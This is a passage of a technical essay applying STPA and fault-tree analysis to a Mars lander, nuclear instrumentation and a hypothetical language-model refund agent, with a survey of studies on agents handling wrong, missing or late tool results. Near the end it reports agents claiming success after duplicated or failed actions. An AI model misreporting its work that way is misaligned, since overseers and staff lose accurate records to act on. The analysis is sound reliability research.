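- The engine controller shuts down the engines when the lander is in the air.
- The touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is in the air.

Yet this is close to what JPL thinks happened at 40 metres. The legs had unfolded at about 1,500 metres, so by then the false signal was over and the sensors should no longer have been reporting contact. But the software never reset its stored value to "no touchdown", so the old signal still counted. Just before the software began acting on the sensors, a separate check was meant to reject any sensor already reporting a touchdown. It used only the two latest readings, so it would have found nothing wrong. The corrected software for NASA's next lander added one line that reset the stored value on every pass. Thomas's class 1 remedy has much the same effect, since it forbids the software to cut the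 engines without an active landing signal.

This shutdown therefore required both a false signal and a program that stored it. An analyst who filled in only the class 2 template might have spent the budget on better sensors and never found the missing line.

Thomas describes the sensors and the computer as working to specification, but this is not quite accurate for the software. According to JPL, the software was supposed to ignore false signals, although the written requirement did not describe this one. Testing could have caught the problem. A second inquiry, in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, found that a design error had left the sensors wrongly wired during the system test, so the false signals did not show up. Nobody repeated the test with the right wiring.

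The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators inferred the cause from tests on the ground. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, called the evidence for early engine shutdown compelling but said the review board he chaired could not rule out other causes. The case is also easy to solve in hindsight, but asking how the lander could vibrate in the air is useful only if someone doing the analysis knows about the legs.

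### A double refund when the record is right

UCA-1 goes into the class 1 template like this:

- The agent issues a refund when the shop has already refunded the order.
- The order record correctly shows the earlier refund.

The analyst first has to decide where the agent's boundary is. A workable rule is to count the record as received if it is in the model's context when the model calls `issue_refund`. If the agent read the record earlier but the software has since replaced it with a summary that omits the refund, the problem belongs in class 2.

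Suppose the agent looks up the order when the customer first writes and again after the customer sends a photograph, and a member of staff pays the refund in between. The first result is "not refunded" and the second is "refunded". Both are in the context, and the agent acts on the first. This resembles the lander's stored signal, except that the agent also has the newer reading. To fix this, the software could remove the old order record, or mark it as out of date, whenever a new one arrives.

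The cause may instead be the decision rule. If the instructions say "refund every parcel that the courier marks as lost", the agent can follow them and pay again even when its input includes the earlier refund. The shop should add the missing exception to the rule. Improving `get_order` would not help, because the agent already has the right information.

Or the customer writes, "The first refund never reached my bank, please send it again." The record correctly shows a refund, but the message makes paying again seem reasonable. Under the stopping rule, the analyst notes that a correct record together with this message leads to a second refund, and goes no further in class 1. Whether the customer is right, mistaken or lying is a question about where the input came from, so it belongs in class 2. One possible remedy is for the agent to pass such requests to staff, who can find out what happened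 to the first payment.

JPL could point to the line of code missing from the lander, but a language model usually has no such line, so a class 1 cause is a guess until somebody tests it. Rerunning the case works here too, for example with the older record removed or the customer's message reworded. The shop should rerun each variation several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

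### A double refund when the record misleads

The class 2 template for UCA-1 is:

- The information that the agent receives does not adequately show that the shop has refunded the order.
- The shop has refunded the order.

The analyst again assumes that nothing has failed. `get_order` is working to specification and reports no earlier refund, so the order database must not contain one. The analyst can now ask the shop's staff how a refund they issued could be missing from the database, and the bookkeeper probably knows of several ways.

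| Cause | What happens | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late feedback | Staff refund the order by hand in the payment system, which updates the order database an hour later | `get_order` reads refunds directly from the payment system |
| Feedback missing from the design | Staff refund the order in store credit, which the database has no field for | The shop keeps one record of refunds of every kind |
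| Lost receipt | The agent's own refund goes through, but the receipt never comes back, so the agent tries again | Each refund gets a unique number, which stays the same if the agent tries again, and the payment system never pays the same number twice |
| Failed lookup | The database is down, and the software around the model returns an empty list of refunds | The software returns "unknown", and the agent waits |
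| Lost from the context | The agent read the correct record, but a summary has since replaced it and omits the refund | The agent looks up the order again immediately before paying |

Only the lost receipt and the failed lookup involve something breaking. The others are ordinary consequences of how the shop does business.

Each remedy has gaps. Reading refunds from the payment system fixes the hour's delay but misses store credit, which never passes through that system. A unique number stops the agent from repeating its own payment, but not from duplicating a refund that staff made by hand, which would have a different number. A fresh lookup restores information that a summary lost, but the result will still be wrong if the database is an hour behind.

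In a class 3 scenario for this UCA, the agent calls `issue_refund` once, but the software around it gets a slow reply and sends the request again, so the payment system receives a second request that the agent never made. In class 4, the payment system receives one request and pays it twice. The agent did nothing wrong in either case, so better feedback to the agent would not have prevented the second payment.

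### Stopping at "the agent believed the wrong thing"

After a double refund, somebody at the shop might write in the incident report that the agent wrongly believed the order had no earlier refund. That is true of the delayed database, the store credit, the failed lookup and the lost record, but each of these needs a different repair. It is false where the agent followed a badly written rule or accepted the customer's story about the bank, because in both cases the agent knew about the earlier refund.

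Thomas says in his slides that identifying a process model is "usually not enough", because the analyst must also find out why the belief arose. Without the reason, the obvious fix is a new instruction, such as "check carefully whether the shop has already refunded the order". That might help an agent that has both an old record and a new one in its context, but if the database is an hour behind, checking it carefully will give the same wrong answer. Calling the error a hallucination, the usual word for a language model's false statements, also fails to explain why the belief arose, since the model invented nothing in most of the cases above.

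The analyst could also keep asking "why" for too long. Staff refund orders by hand because customers phone them, customers phone because parcels go missing, and so on. Thomas looks for solutions at the level of the template first, and refines a scenario further if that does not produce one. The shop might decide straight away that the payment system should refuse any refund that takes the total above what the customer paid. This would stop most double refunds, whatever the agent believed. The detailed causes are still useful because they show which double refunds the limit would miss. If staff have already refunded the order in store credit, the payment system has no record of it and will issue a second refund.

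Leveson and Thomas also warn against only listing single factors, such as "database delay" or "lost receipt". Such a list hides how the factors combine. The database delay leads to a double refund only if staff refund an order by hand and the agent handles a request for the same order within the hour. That may be less of a coincidence than it seems, since a customer worried about a parcel may well phone the shop and write to it on the same afternoon.

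## Adding unsafe information flows to a fault tree

STPA can explain how a false order record leads the refund agent to pay twice, but it does not show whether the false record is enough by itself or something else must also go wrong. A fault tree can show this if it includes the false record as an event. When nuclear engineers began to put STPA results into fault trees, they included unsafe commands but left out the bad information that led to them, which a later group added as a separate event.

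### Unsafe commands in the tree

Nuclear plants are replacing analog controls with digital ones, which can give a wrong command without any part breaking. The Electric Power Research Institute sponsored a review of hazard analysis methods to see which could deal with this. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power* (Williams and Clark, 2019) reports that no single method was good enough. Fault trees, for example, were poor at finding new kinds of digital failure, which STPA did well. The institute and Sandia National Laboratories therefore combined the two in a method called HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems).

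HAZCADS uses the first three steps of STPA, which end with a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs). The analyst also draws an ordinary fault tree of hardware failures, then adds each UCA wherever it would have the same effect as one of those failures, producing an "STPA-informed fault tree". Williams and Clark's *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* shows this on a small test rig, where a tank drains if its pump stops and its valve is open. The valve may be open because it stuck, or because its controller sent "open" at the wrong time or failed to send "close". Adding the UCAs increased the tree from 7 events to 30.

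Some of the rig's cut sets contained two unsafe commands from the same device, either an operator's workstation or a network switch. One faulty or hacked device could produce both commands, so these cut sets may be no safer than those with a single event.

Williams and Clark also analysed a larger example, an invented feedwater system, which carries heat away from a reactor. The ordinary tree had 36 cut sets and the combined tree had 256. Of these 256, 100 contained only unsafe commands, so the plant could lose the system without any hardware failing. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, and Williams and Clark suggest that the plant could concentrate its security budget on the other ten. That advice is a little risky because the tree included hardware failures and unsafe commands but no false readings, so a component might be absent because the only harm it can do is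 to give another a false reading.

HAZCADS also gave little guidance on backups. Safety systems in nuclear plants often have several identical channels, called divisions, and a fault in their shared software can disable all of them. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2020) introduced RESHA (Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis) to find such faults. The analyst draws the control structure in layers, from whole divisions down to single modules, and lists the UCAs for each. Where identical copies have the same UCA, the analyst adds an event in which they all fail together.

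Shorthill and colleagues tried RESHA on a digital system that shuts down a reactor. They first analyzed only its automatic protection system, which has four divisions. Thirteen single events could defeat it, eight in software and five in hardware, and all were common cause failures. When they included the three other ways of shutting down the reactor, the smallest cut set had four events. The finding of thirteen single events depends on the assumption that parts with the same function are identical.

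In the last of RESHA's seven steps, the analyst considers bad feedback while looking for the causes of the unsafe commands. By then the analyst has already solved the fault tree. The tree includes sensor breakdowns but not programs that distort a reading on its way to a controller, so the analyst can name such a program later as a cause but won't find it in any cut set.

### A display that gives no commands

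The Korean-designed APR-1400 reactor has a safety display that shows operators the state of the core and sounds alarms but cannot operate the reactor. *Failure Mechanism Traceability and Application in Human System Interface of Nuclear Power* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) points out that HAZCADS and RESHA give an analyst no software events to put in the fault tree for this display, because they take those events from a list of unsafe commands. Yet if the display shows a safe temperature while the core overheats, the operators may not shut the reactor down.

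Chen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory and three universities found the same gap in ordinary control systems. Their example is a pressurizer, a tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water at the right pressure. When the pressure rises too far, a controller turns on a spray that lowers it. A sensor measures the pressure as a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the voltage into a number for the controller. If the converter's software turns a high pressure into a normal-looking number, the controller leaves the spray off. This is a UCA, but the fault is in the converter.

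Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of explanation for such a case. The *failure mode* is what went wrong, which here is that the controller did not act. The *failure mechanism* is how that happened; for instance, the controller may never have received the reading. The *root cause* is the specific condition that caused it, such as a misconfigured link between two devices. An *unsafe information flow* (UIF) is a failure mechanism in the feedback path. Chen and colleagues use "failure" for any undesirable outcome, including one that the designers built in by mistake, so a UIF can occur even when no part is broken.

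They deliberately stop before the root cause, at a point where Leveson and Thomas would call the scenario unfinished.

### Four types of UIF

Chen and colleagues modelled their four types of UIF on the four types of UCA.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Unsafe information flow | Example of the UIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The controller does not give a command when needed | Feedback is missing when needed | The converter sends no pressure value |
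| B | The controller gives a command when not needed | Feedback arrives when not needed | An alarm sounds at normal pressure |
| C | The command is early, late or out of order | Feedback is early, late, out of sync or out of order | The pressure value is a minute old |
| D | The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The value is too low, too high or not a usable number | The converter reports a high pressure as normal |

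Type B applies to alarms and other signals that a device sends only occasionally. It does not apply to a sensor that reports continuously, because the controller always needs that reading.

The parallel is weakest for type D, because a reading that is too high has the wrong content, not the wrong duration like a command that lasts too long. Chen and colleagues also don't show that their four types cover every kind of bad feedback, and some cases are hard to place. For example, an analyst could file a sensor's reading of zero speed from an aircraft's locked wheel under type D, but the sensor would pass any accuracy test.

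The letters also differ between papers. *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (Chen, Dinh and colleagues, 2021), a related study of the reactor display, uses seven types. A and B are the same, but C means too early, D too late, E in the wrong order, F too long or too much, and G too short or too little. A late reading is type C in one paper and type D in the other, so it is safer to write "late" beside the letter.

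The definition of a UIF also varies. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2022) defines it as a signal received from outside the controller that is erroneous, falsified or incorrect. Taken literally, this definition excludes type A, in which a reading never arrives.

### Which devices and which information count

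The converter is an *intermediate processor*. It converts or alters information for other parts of the system, but it does not take the original measurement and has no authority to act. Chen and colleagues count only physically separate devices as intermediate processors, because a program may have hundreds of variables and adding an event for each would make the tree unmanageable.

That limit does not suit the refund agent, whose retriever, ranker and summariser may be programs on one computer. A better test is whether a part can change the content of an observation by itself. The analyst also used this test to decide what to draw inside `search_policy`.

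Chen and colleagues sort failure mechanisms by where the defect is. If programmers set the wrong pressure limit in a controller, the fault is internal to the controller. A damaged wire, electrical noise, a deliberately faked signal or a converter with a software error is external to it. But the software error is internal to the converter, so the label depends on which device the analyst is examining.

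A UIF is worth modelling only if the analyst can trace it, through any number of devices, to a controller (possibly a person) that uses the information. If no controller acts on the pressure value, a wrong conversion cannot affect the pressure.

This rule is harder to apply to a language model because anything in the context can influence the model's decision. Suppose `get_order` also returned the parcel's weight. The refund rules do not mention weight, but a wrong weight could still change the decision, so the shop would have to test whether it does. The rule also covers only information sent to a controller, so a search query that leaks a customer's address still needs its own entry as a control action.

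### Building the tree

For the pressurizer, the method of Chen and colleagues works like this:

1. Choose the top event, here that the spray stays off although the pressure is high.
2. Draw the hardware failures that could cause it. Give each digital device two empty branches, one for its own software and one for the devices it depends on.
3. In the controller's software branch, enter the UCAs that come from its own faults, such as a pressure limit that is set too high.
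4. In the controller's dependency branch, enter the converter, with branches of its own. The converter gives no commands, so its software branch contains UIFs.
5. Do the same for whatever the converter depends on, and continue until no dependencies are left.

The result is a small tree in which every gate is an OR gate:

```
The spray stays off although the pressure is high
  |
  +-- Controller hardware fails
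  +-- Controller software: pressure limit too high    (UCA, type A)
  +-- Converter gives the controller bad information
        |
        +-- Converter hardware fails
        +-- Converter software: high reads as normal  (UIF, type D)
        +-- Pressure sensor fails
```

Each software fault is in the branch of the device where it starts. The tree has five basic events, and each is a minimal cut set by itself.

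Suppose the plant adds a second sensor and a second converter, and the controller turns on the spray if either converter reports high pressure. A hardware failure in one line now keeps the spray off only if the other line has one as well. Each line has two possible hardware failures, which makes four cut sets of two events. But if both converters run the same software, one error can make both report normal pressure. Following RESHA, the analyst enters this error as one shared event, which can still keep the spray off by itself. The extra equipment has reduced the number of single faults that can do so from five to three.

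### When the two layouts are equivalent

Chen and colleagues put UIFs and UCAs in separate branches of the fault tree. They argue that the result is the same as drawing each UIF underneath the UCA it causes.

Take two UCAs, one in which the spray never starts and one in which it starts late. Let *c1* be a controller fault that causes the first and *c2* a controller fault that causes the second. Let *m* be a missing reading and *w* a reading that is too low, and suppose that either of these can cause either UCA. With the UIFs underneath the UCAs, the top event happens if

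(c1 OR m OR w) OR (c2 OR m OR w)

Repeating an event in an OR adds nothing, because "A or A" is just A. The expression therefore shrinks to

c1 OR c2 OR m OR w

The separate branches give (c1 OR c2) OR (m OR w), which is the same thing. Either way there are four minimal cut sets.

The separate layout is also more practical because an analyst can add dependency branches to an existing tree without changing its UCAs, and can compare the number of faults inside the controller with the number outside it. It avoids a problem in the other layout, where a missing reading makes both UCAs true at once, although a controller cannot both withhold a command and give it late.

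This depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption, which they call reasonable, that under the worst conditions a UIF always triggers a UCA. Suppose instead that a low reading keeps the spray off only if nobody notices a second gauge that shows the true pressure (condition *n*). With the UIFs underneath the UCAs, the analyst can write "w AND n", and the low reading is no longer a cut set by itself. In the separate branches, *w* is still a cut set by itself, so the two trees give different answers.

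Leaving out *n* is conservative. It exaggerates the effect of a bad reading but never hides a danger, which suits STPA's worst-case approach. But an analyst may be drawing the tree to find out whether one bad observation is enough to cause a hazard, and leaving out *n* assumes that it is. In their study of the reactor display, Chen and colleagues assume that misleading data always make the operator fail, though they concede that failure isn't guaranteed and that finding out would take a separate study of human reliability.

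An order record that wrongly shows no earlier refund causes the refund agent to pay twice only if someone requests a refund and the agent is not swayed by contrary evidence, such as an earlier message in which the customer thanks the shop for the refund. Refund requests are so common that the analyst can assume one will occur. An independent source that contradicts the record is a safeguard, so the analyst should add its failure to the tree under an AND gate with the record error.

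Repeated events matter more under an AND gate. Suppose the software around the agent checks for earlier refunds before it pays. A double refund then requires the agent to ask for it and the check to let it through. Let *d* be an order database that is an hour behind, *a* the agent misreading a correct record, and *s* a bug in the check. If the agent and the check both read that database, the double refund happens if

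(d OR a) AND (d OR s)

which simplifies to

d OR (a AND s)

The late database can cause a double refund by itself, while the misreading causes one only if the check also has a bug. If the check read the payment system instead, *d* would drop out of the second bracket, and the late database would also cause a double refund only if the check had a bug.

### A drone's sensor and a reactor's display

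Chen and colleagues tried their method on two systems. One was a sensor unit from Virginia Commonwealth University that gives a drone's autopilot the pressure and temperature readings it uses to calculate altitude. The top event was the drone hitting the ground because of an incorrect reading.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which no component is broken. A pressure sensor reports absolute pressure by default, but the microcontroller, the small computer that processes the readings, is programmed for a difference between two pressures. The unit may then report that the change in pressure is always positive, which gives the autopilot false information. They recommend adding a second microcontroller in parallel and software that uses the three sensors as backups for one another. A second microcontroller with the same program would produce the same error, but comparing the sensors might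 expose it.

Chen and colleagues identify readings above the true value as the dangerous ones. For static air pressure, readings below the true value seem more likely to be dangerous. Pressure falls with height, so a reading that is too high would make the drone seem lower than it is, and the autopilot would climb. The direction of an error also matters for the refund agent, since a false "not refunded" leads to a second refund (UCA-1) and a false "refunded" leads the agent to withhold money that the shop owes (UCA-4). Chen and colleagues treat all of a device's outputs as one batch and count any wrong value as a UIF. This keeps the tree small, but for `get_order` it would merge two errors with opposite effects.

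The other system was a model of the reactor display, pieced together from public documents. It has two divisions, each with twelve digital components: two converters, five calculators and five alarms. The top event was the reactor failing to shut down when it should. The only controller in the diagram is the human operator, whose unsafe control action (UCA) is failing to shut the reactor down, so every unsafe information flow (UIF) has to lead to the operator.

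They found 43 minimal cut sets made up of software faults. In one, the calculators in both divisions report a core temperature that is too low. In another, the alarm for coolant temperature at the core outlet does not sound in either division. The related study of the display also reports 43 cut sets, each containing a single event.

The fault that spreads furthest is in the converter for one set of temperature sensors in the reactor vessel. If the converter's output is too low, it affects nine of the twelve components in a division. Judging by the list of components, these are the converter itself, four calculators and the four alarms that depend on them. An operator who compared the instruments would find that they agreed, because they all had the same wrong data.

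The 43 cut sets describe the model and don't show how safe a real reactor is. Chen and colleagues assumed that the two divisions run identical software, because the public documents did not say otherwise. They also left out the plant's other displays, which could warn the operator if this one was wrong. The display also involves some commands, since the related study includes a controller that heats some of the temperature sensors and lists three UCAs for that controller.

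The main recommendation was to make the two divisions different from each other, or to hold one of the backup displays to the same safety standard. A fault tree with only hardware failures and unsafe commands would have given less reason for this, since most of the shared faults are in devices that don't issue commands.

### Cause, event or unsafe control action

Leveson and Thomas treat bad feedback as a cause of unsafe control actions (UCAs). Thomas later gave it its own class of scenarios, but these still explain why a UCA occurs. Chen and colleagues also treat bad feedback as a cause of UCAs, but make it a separate event so that it can appear in a cut set.

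Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, go further and define UCAs as unsafe "control actions or feedback". They analysed a planned test flight in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another, while a safety filter corrects commands that could cause a collision. Their list of UCAs includes the aircraft's sensors and software giving a wrong estimate of its position and motion. Their tables also list this fault as a possible cause of an unsafe command from the safety filter.

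This approach requires the analyst to examine every signal both where it is sent and where it is received. Hobbs and colleagues require the lead aircraft to check that each value in its position reports is plausible before sending it, and the other aircraft to check it again on arrival. An analyst who looked only at commands might have missed the first check. But Hobbs and colleagues admit that the requirements become repetitive. The broader definition also blurs what a UCA is. In their entry for a wrong estimate, the estimate leads to a hazard only through a command that somebody bases on it. Their entries for missing and late estimates name no hazard, although Leveson and Thomas require every UCA to have one.

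The refund agent's analyst would do better to reserve unsafe control actions (UCAs) for commands and enter bad observations as unsafe information flows (UIFs). `get_order` cannot pay anyone, so a false record costs the shop money only when the agent or another controller acts on it.

UIFs should not reveal new hazards to an analyst who already does a full STPA, because its fourth step covers feedback that is missing, late or wrong. Indeed, Bao and colleagues describe UIFs as one class of causal factor within STPA. STPA can also handle a display without commands, since the analyst can draw the operator as the controller, as Chen and colleagues ended up doing. In HAZCADS and RESHA, however, the analyst builds the tree before looking for causes. UIFs then add events that were missing from the tree, including single faults that reach several components at once. Chen and colleagues did not run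 an ordinary STPA on the same display for comparison, so their results support the claim in their title, that UIFs make faults easier to trace, but do not show that UIFs uncover more faults.

Adding a UIF to a fault tree also does not reveal what causes it. Thomas imagines a safety assessment of the Mars Polar Lander which says that all three touchdown sensors must fail to fool the software, and puts the odds at one in a billion. Replacing "sensor fails" with "sensor gives a false touchdown signal" would widen the event to include sensors that work properly. But an analyst who joined three such events with an AND gate and treated them as independent could still calculate a tiny probability. The analyst has to know that the legs shake when they unfold to see that one cause can produce all three signals.

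## Tool results that are wrong, missing or late without an attacker

Networks lose replies, databases go out of date and searches return the wrong page without anyone meaning harm. An analyst can add these faults to the refund agent's fault tree by checking each tool for the four types of unsafe information flow (UIF). Chen and colleagues developed those types for instrument readings and alarms, but much of what the agent reads is prose.

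### Four types, five tools

Each cell below holds one invented case and the unsafe control action (UCA) it can cause.

| Tool | A: missing | B: not needed | C: early, late or out of order | D: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | The photograph of a broken vase does not load. **UCA-4** | An out-of-office reply arrives as a new message. **None** | "The parcel has turned up" sits in a queue for an hour. **UCA-2** | The ticket system confuses two customers with the same name and gives the other one's address. **UCA-3** |
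| `search_policy` | The search finds no rule on lost parcels. **UCA-4** | The laxer rules for business customers come back as well. **UCA-2** | The search returns last year's rules. **UCA-2** | A typing error turns a 14-day limit into 41 days. **UCA-2** |
| `get_order` | The delivery status is blank. **UCA-4** | The record includes a notice about the courier's opening hours. **None** | The record does not yet show a refund that staff paid an hour ago. **UCA-1** | The amount reads 400 euros instead of 40. **H-1, but no UCA on the list** |
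| `issue_refund` | The confirmation times out, and the agent pays again. **UCA-1** | A second copy of the confirmation arrives. **None** | The confirmation of an older refund arrives now, and the agent takes it for this one. **UCA-4** | The confirmation reports success, but the bank rejected the payment. **UCA-4** |
| `send_email` | No receipt arrives, and the agent sends the customer the same email twice. **None** | The mail system adds an advertisement to its receipt. **None** | The agent closes the case before it learns that its request for a photograph bounced. **UCA-4** | The receipt wrongly reports a failure, so the agent tries a neighbour's address from the ticket. **UCA-3** |

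The wrong amount leads to a refund of the wrong size, which none of the four UCAs covers. Working forward from bad observations is another way to find such gaps.

Five cases lead to no UCA, and four of those are type B. The analyst could leave all five out of the tree, but an irrelevant line may still affect what a language model does, as with the parcel's weight.

One unneeded line in a prompt can change how a model handles a timeout. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told three OpenAI models that a software task had timed out and that they could safely repeat it with the original idempotency key, a unique number like the one that lets a payment system recognise a repeated refund. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also showed an invalid key, labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the right key in 10 trials and tried the invalid one in 11. When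 the label was "Alternative key string", Luna reused the right key in 39 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were right every time. The "None" in the table is therefore a guess until the shop has tested it.

### When the confirmation never comes

Suppose the agent calls `issue_refund` and the call times out. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries what the agent sees, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. A timeout is a fault in the response channel, so the refund may still have gone through. Looking it up may not show whether it did. Liu and colleagues point out that when a look-up finds nothing, the request may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded but not yet show in the record.

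*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on six simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. The test software injected faults and kept its own log of every action that took effect, so it could count duplicates without relying on the agents' reports. When a service had carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs.

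The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way. The rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Typically the agent checked for the action, found no sign of it and sent the request again, and both requests went through.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this if the service has no way to recognise a repeated request. Suppose an agent always gets a refund paid within ten minutes, even when the original request fails. It must then resend a failed request within that time. If the original has not failed but takes eleven minutes to arrive, every check in the first ten minutes gives the same result as if it had failed, so the agent resends it and the shop pays twice. Waiting helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay.

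In the fault tree, this double refund needs two UIFs joined by an AND gate. The confirmation is missing (type A), and the look-up comes too early to show the payment (type C). The gate offers little protection because one slow request causes both.

Li also made the network deliver some requests twice while reporting an ordinary success. The strongest models then had a duplicate rate of 74%, but this is not a UIF because the fault was on the control path.

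The percentages do not apply directly to a shop. Repeating a refund was harmless in Li's billing service, so the duplicates came from other actions, such as sending emails and opening tickets. A shop's risk depends on whether repeating a refund is also harmless in its own payment system. The tasks also told the agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates of requests still on their way rose from 58% to 71%.

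### Where the types do not fit prose

Type D suits numbers. A range check could stop a 4,000-euro refund on a lamp, but it can't be applied to text. Four kinds of faulty text fit the types poorly, and each needs its own question.

| Fault | Example | Nearest type | Question to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but false | "Express orders are not refundable", when the shop has no such rule | D | Which other source would contradict this if it were false? |
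| True once, but out of date | The 30-day return limit that the shop cut to 14 days | C | When did this apply, and what would show that something has replaced it? |
| True, but about something else | The refund rule for furniture, when the customer bought a lamp | D | Does the text apply to this order, this product and this kind of customer? |
| Cut short, but apparently complete | A refund rule without its exception | A | How could the agent tell that something is missing? |

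Agents are more likely to repeat a false statement from a tool when the statement is plausible. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models real web search results in which they had replaced the answer to a factual question. False answers that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the right one appeared in the models' final answers 68.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for invented names and implausible figures and 12.6% for answers to unrelated questions.

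The refund agent is more exposed to errors if another model summarises the policies for it. In a test where one model wrote a report on a long document and another answered questions from the report, a false claim in the report reached the answer 94.7% of the time.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, found that wrong categories were harder for models to spot than wrong numbers. They took records from real e-commerce software, changed one value to something plausible, and had ten models continue from there. In one illustration, a user who watches local football gets the label "blockchain" because one video mentioned it. The models noticed about a third of the errors that moved a number into a neighbouring range, but only 10% to 12% of wrong categories.

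**Out of date.** Type C concerns timing, but `search_policy` can return last year's rules instantly and word for word. A tool result can also go out of date after the agent has read it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) explains that the result is a snapshot of something that may change. Zhang and colleagues list outdated values among their seven kinds of error but did not test them, because their agents had no earlier or dated evidence, which an agent needs to recognise an outdated value. The refund agent has the same problem if the shop's policy pages carry no dates.

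An outdated rule can also come from the customer, who may write "I'm within your 30 days". *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models' memory with 400 scenarios in which a stored fact had stopped being true, and found that models often accept an outdated assumption in a question.

A tool can return a correct answer to a different question from the one the agent asked. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examines services that ignore part of a request. If an agent asks how many orders are both lost and unpaid, the service might ignore "unpaid" and count every lost order. Of 15 public research services, 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request, for example by ignoring a misspelled filter or returning only part of a list.

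When simulated services had such faults, seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 59% to 89%. In a version with retail orders, the open-weight models were wrong in 78.6% of runs with faults. But they were right in only 36.2% of retail runs without faults, so the faults explain only part of the 78.6%.

Nothing in these replies showed that they were wrong, but further requests could. The lost orders that are unpaid and the lost orders that are not must add up to all the lost orders:

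N(lost and unpaid) + N(lost and not unpaid) = N(lost)

If there are 12 lost orders and the service ignores the payment filter, both counts on the left are 12, and their sum, 24, does not equal 12. The analyst can't check a paragraph about furniture this way, so the analyst has to ask what it applies to.

A tool result that is cut short may look complete, whereas a blank one is easy to recognise as missing. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four models on tasks with real files and databases while tools failed in nine ways. The agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned only part of its data without an error, and in 15.3% when a tool refused access. One agent added up half the rows and gave total revenue as 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. A missing exception in a refund rule is probably harder to catch than missing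 rows in a table, because someone can check the number of rows.

### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Most of these experiments measured what agents answered, but a UCA is something an agent does or fails to do. A bad observation leads to a UCA only if the agent misses the error or carries on in spite of it, and then bases a command on that observation.

Sun and colleagues (2024) found that language models often accepted a faulty calculator's answers, which suggested that agents miss silent errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a faulty result and how they acted. Kraishan tested Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models, each with and without extended reasoning, on tasks such as trading and booking travel. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool gave an error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a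 wrong value in the usual format. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked properly, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents noticed plausible wrong values much less often, between 21% and 34% of the time depending on the model. They counted an agent as noticing only if it identified the anomaly and tried to address it. Their errors were also subtler than Kraishan's, which included numbers off by 20% to 60% and lists with an item removed.

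The wrong values had little effect on what Kraishan's agents did. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs left the simulated system in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan explains that a wrong value an agent only reads changes its report more than its actions. This offers the shop limited reassurance, because its agent reads the order record to decide whether to pay.

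*PlanBench-XL* (2026) comes closer to the refund agent's situation. After a tool silently returned a wrong value, agents used that value as an input to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases. They never used an error message this way. Unlike a wrong value in a search query, which may be harmless, a wrong amount in `issue_refund` does harm. None of these experiments measured how often an agent pays a refund because of an outdated flag or policy.

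A wrong answer can still cause harm if a person acts on it. Shop staff are controllers too, and they rely on the agent's case log. In Li's experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that six models given a failed tool call under ordinary instructions claimed success in 22.8% of responses. If the refund agent logs a failed payment as paid, the log is a type D UIF for the staff, who may turn the customer away when the customer phones.

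### Do capable models check their sources?

Some evidence suggests that these problems will fade as models improve, because a capable model will check a doubtful result. The strongest models in Li's study almost always handled a lost reply correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra ignored the misleading key that confused Luna. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also coped better than open-weight models with the errors in Zhang and colleagues' study. They kept 52% of their normal success rate on average, compared with 39% for the open-weight models.

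Models also don't always defer to their tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited more than 32,000 attempts at mathematics problems. In wrong attempts where the model's reasoning conflicted with a tool's output, the model followed its own reasoning more than half the time.

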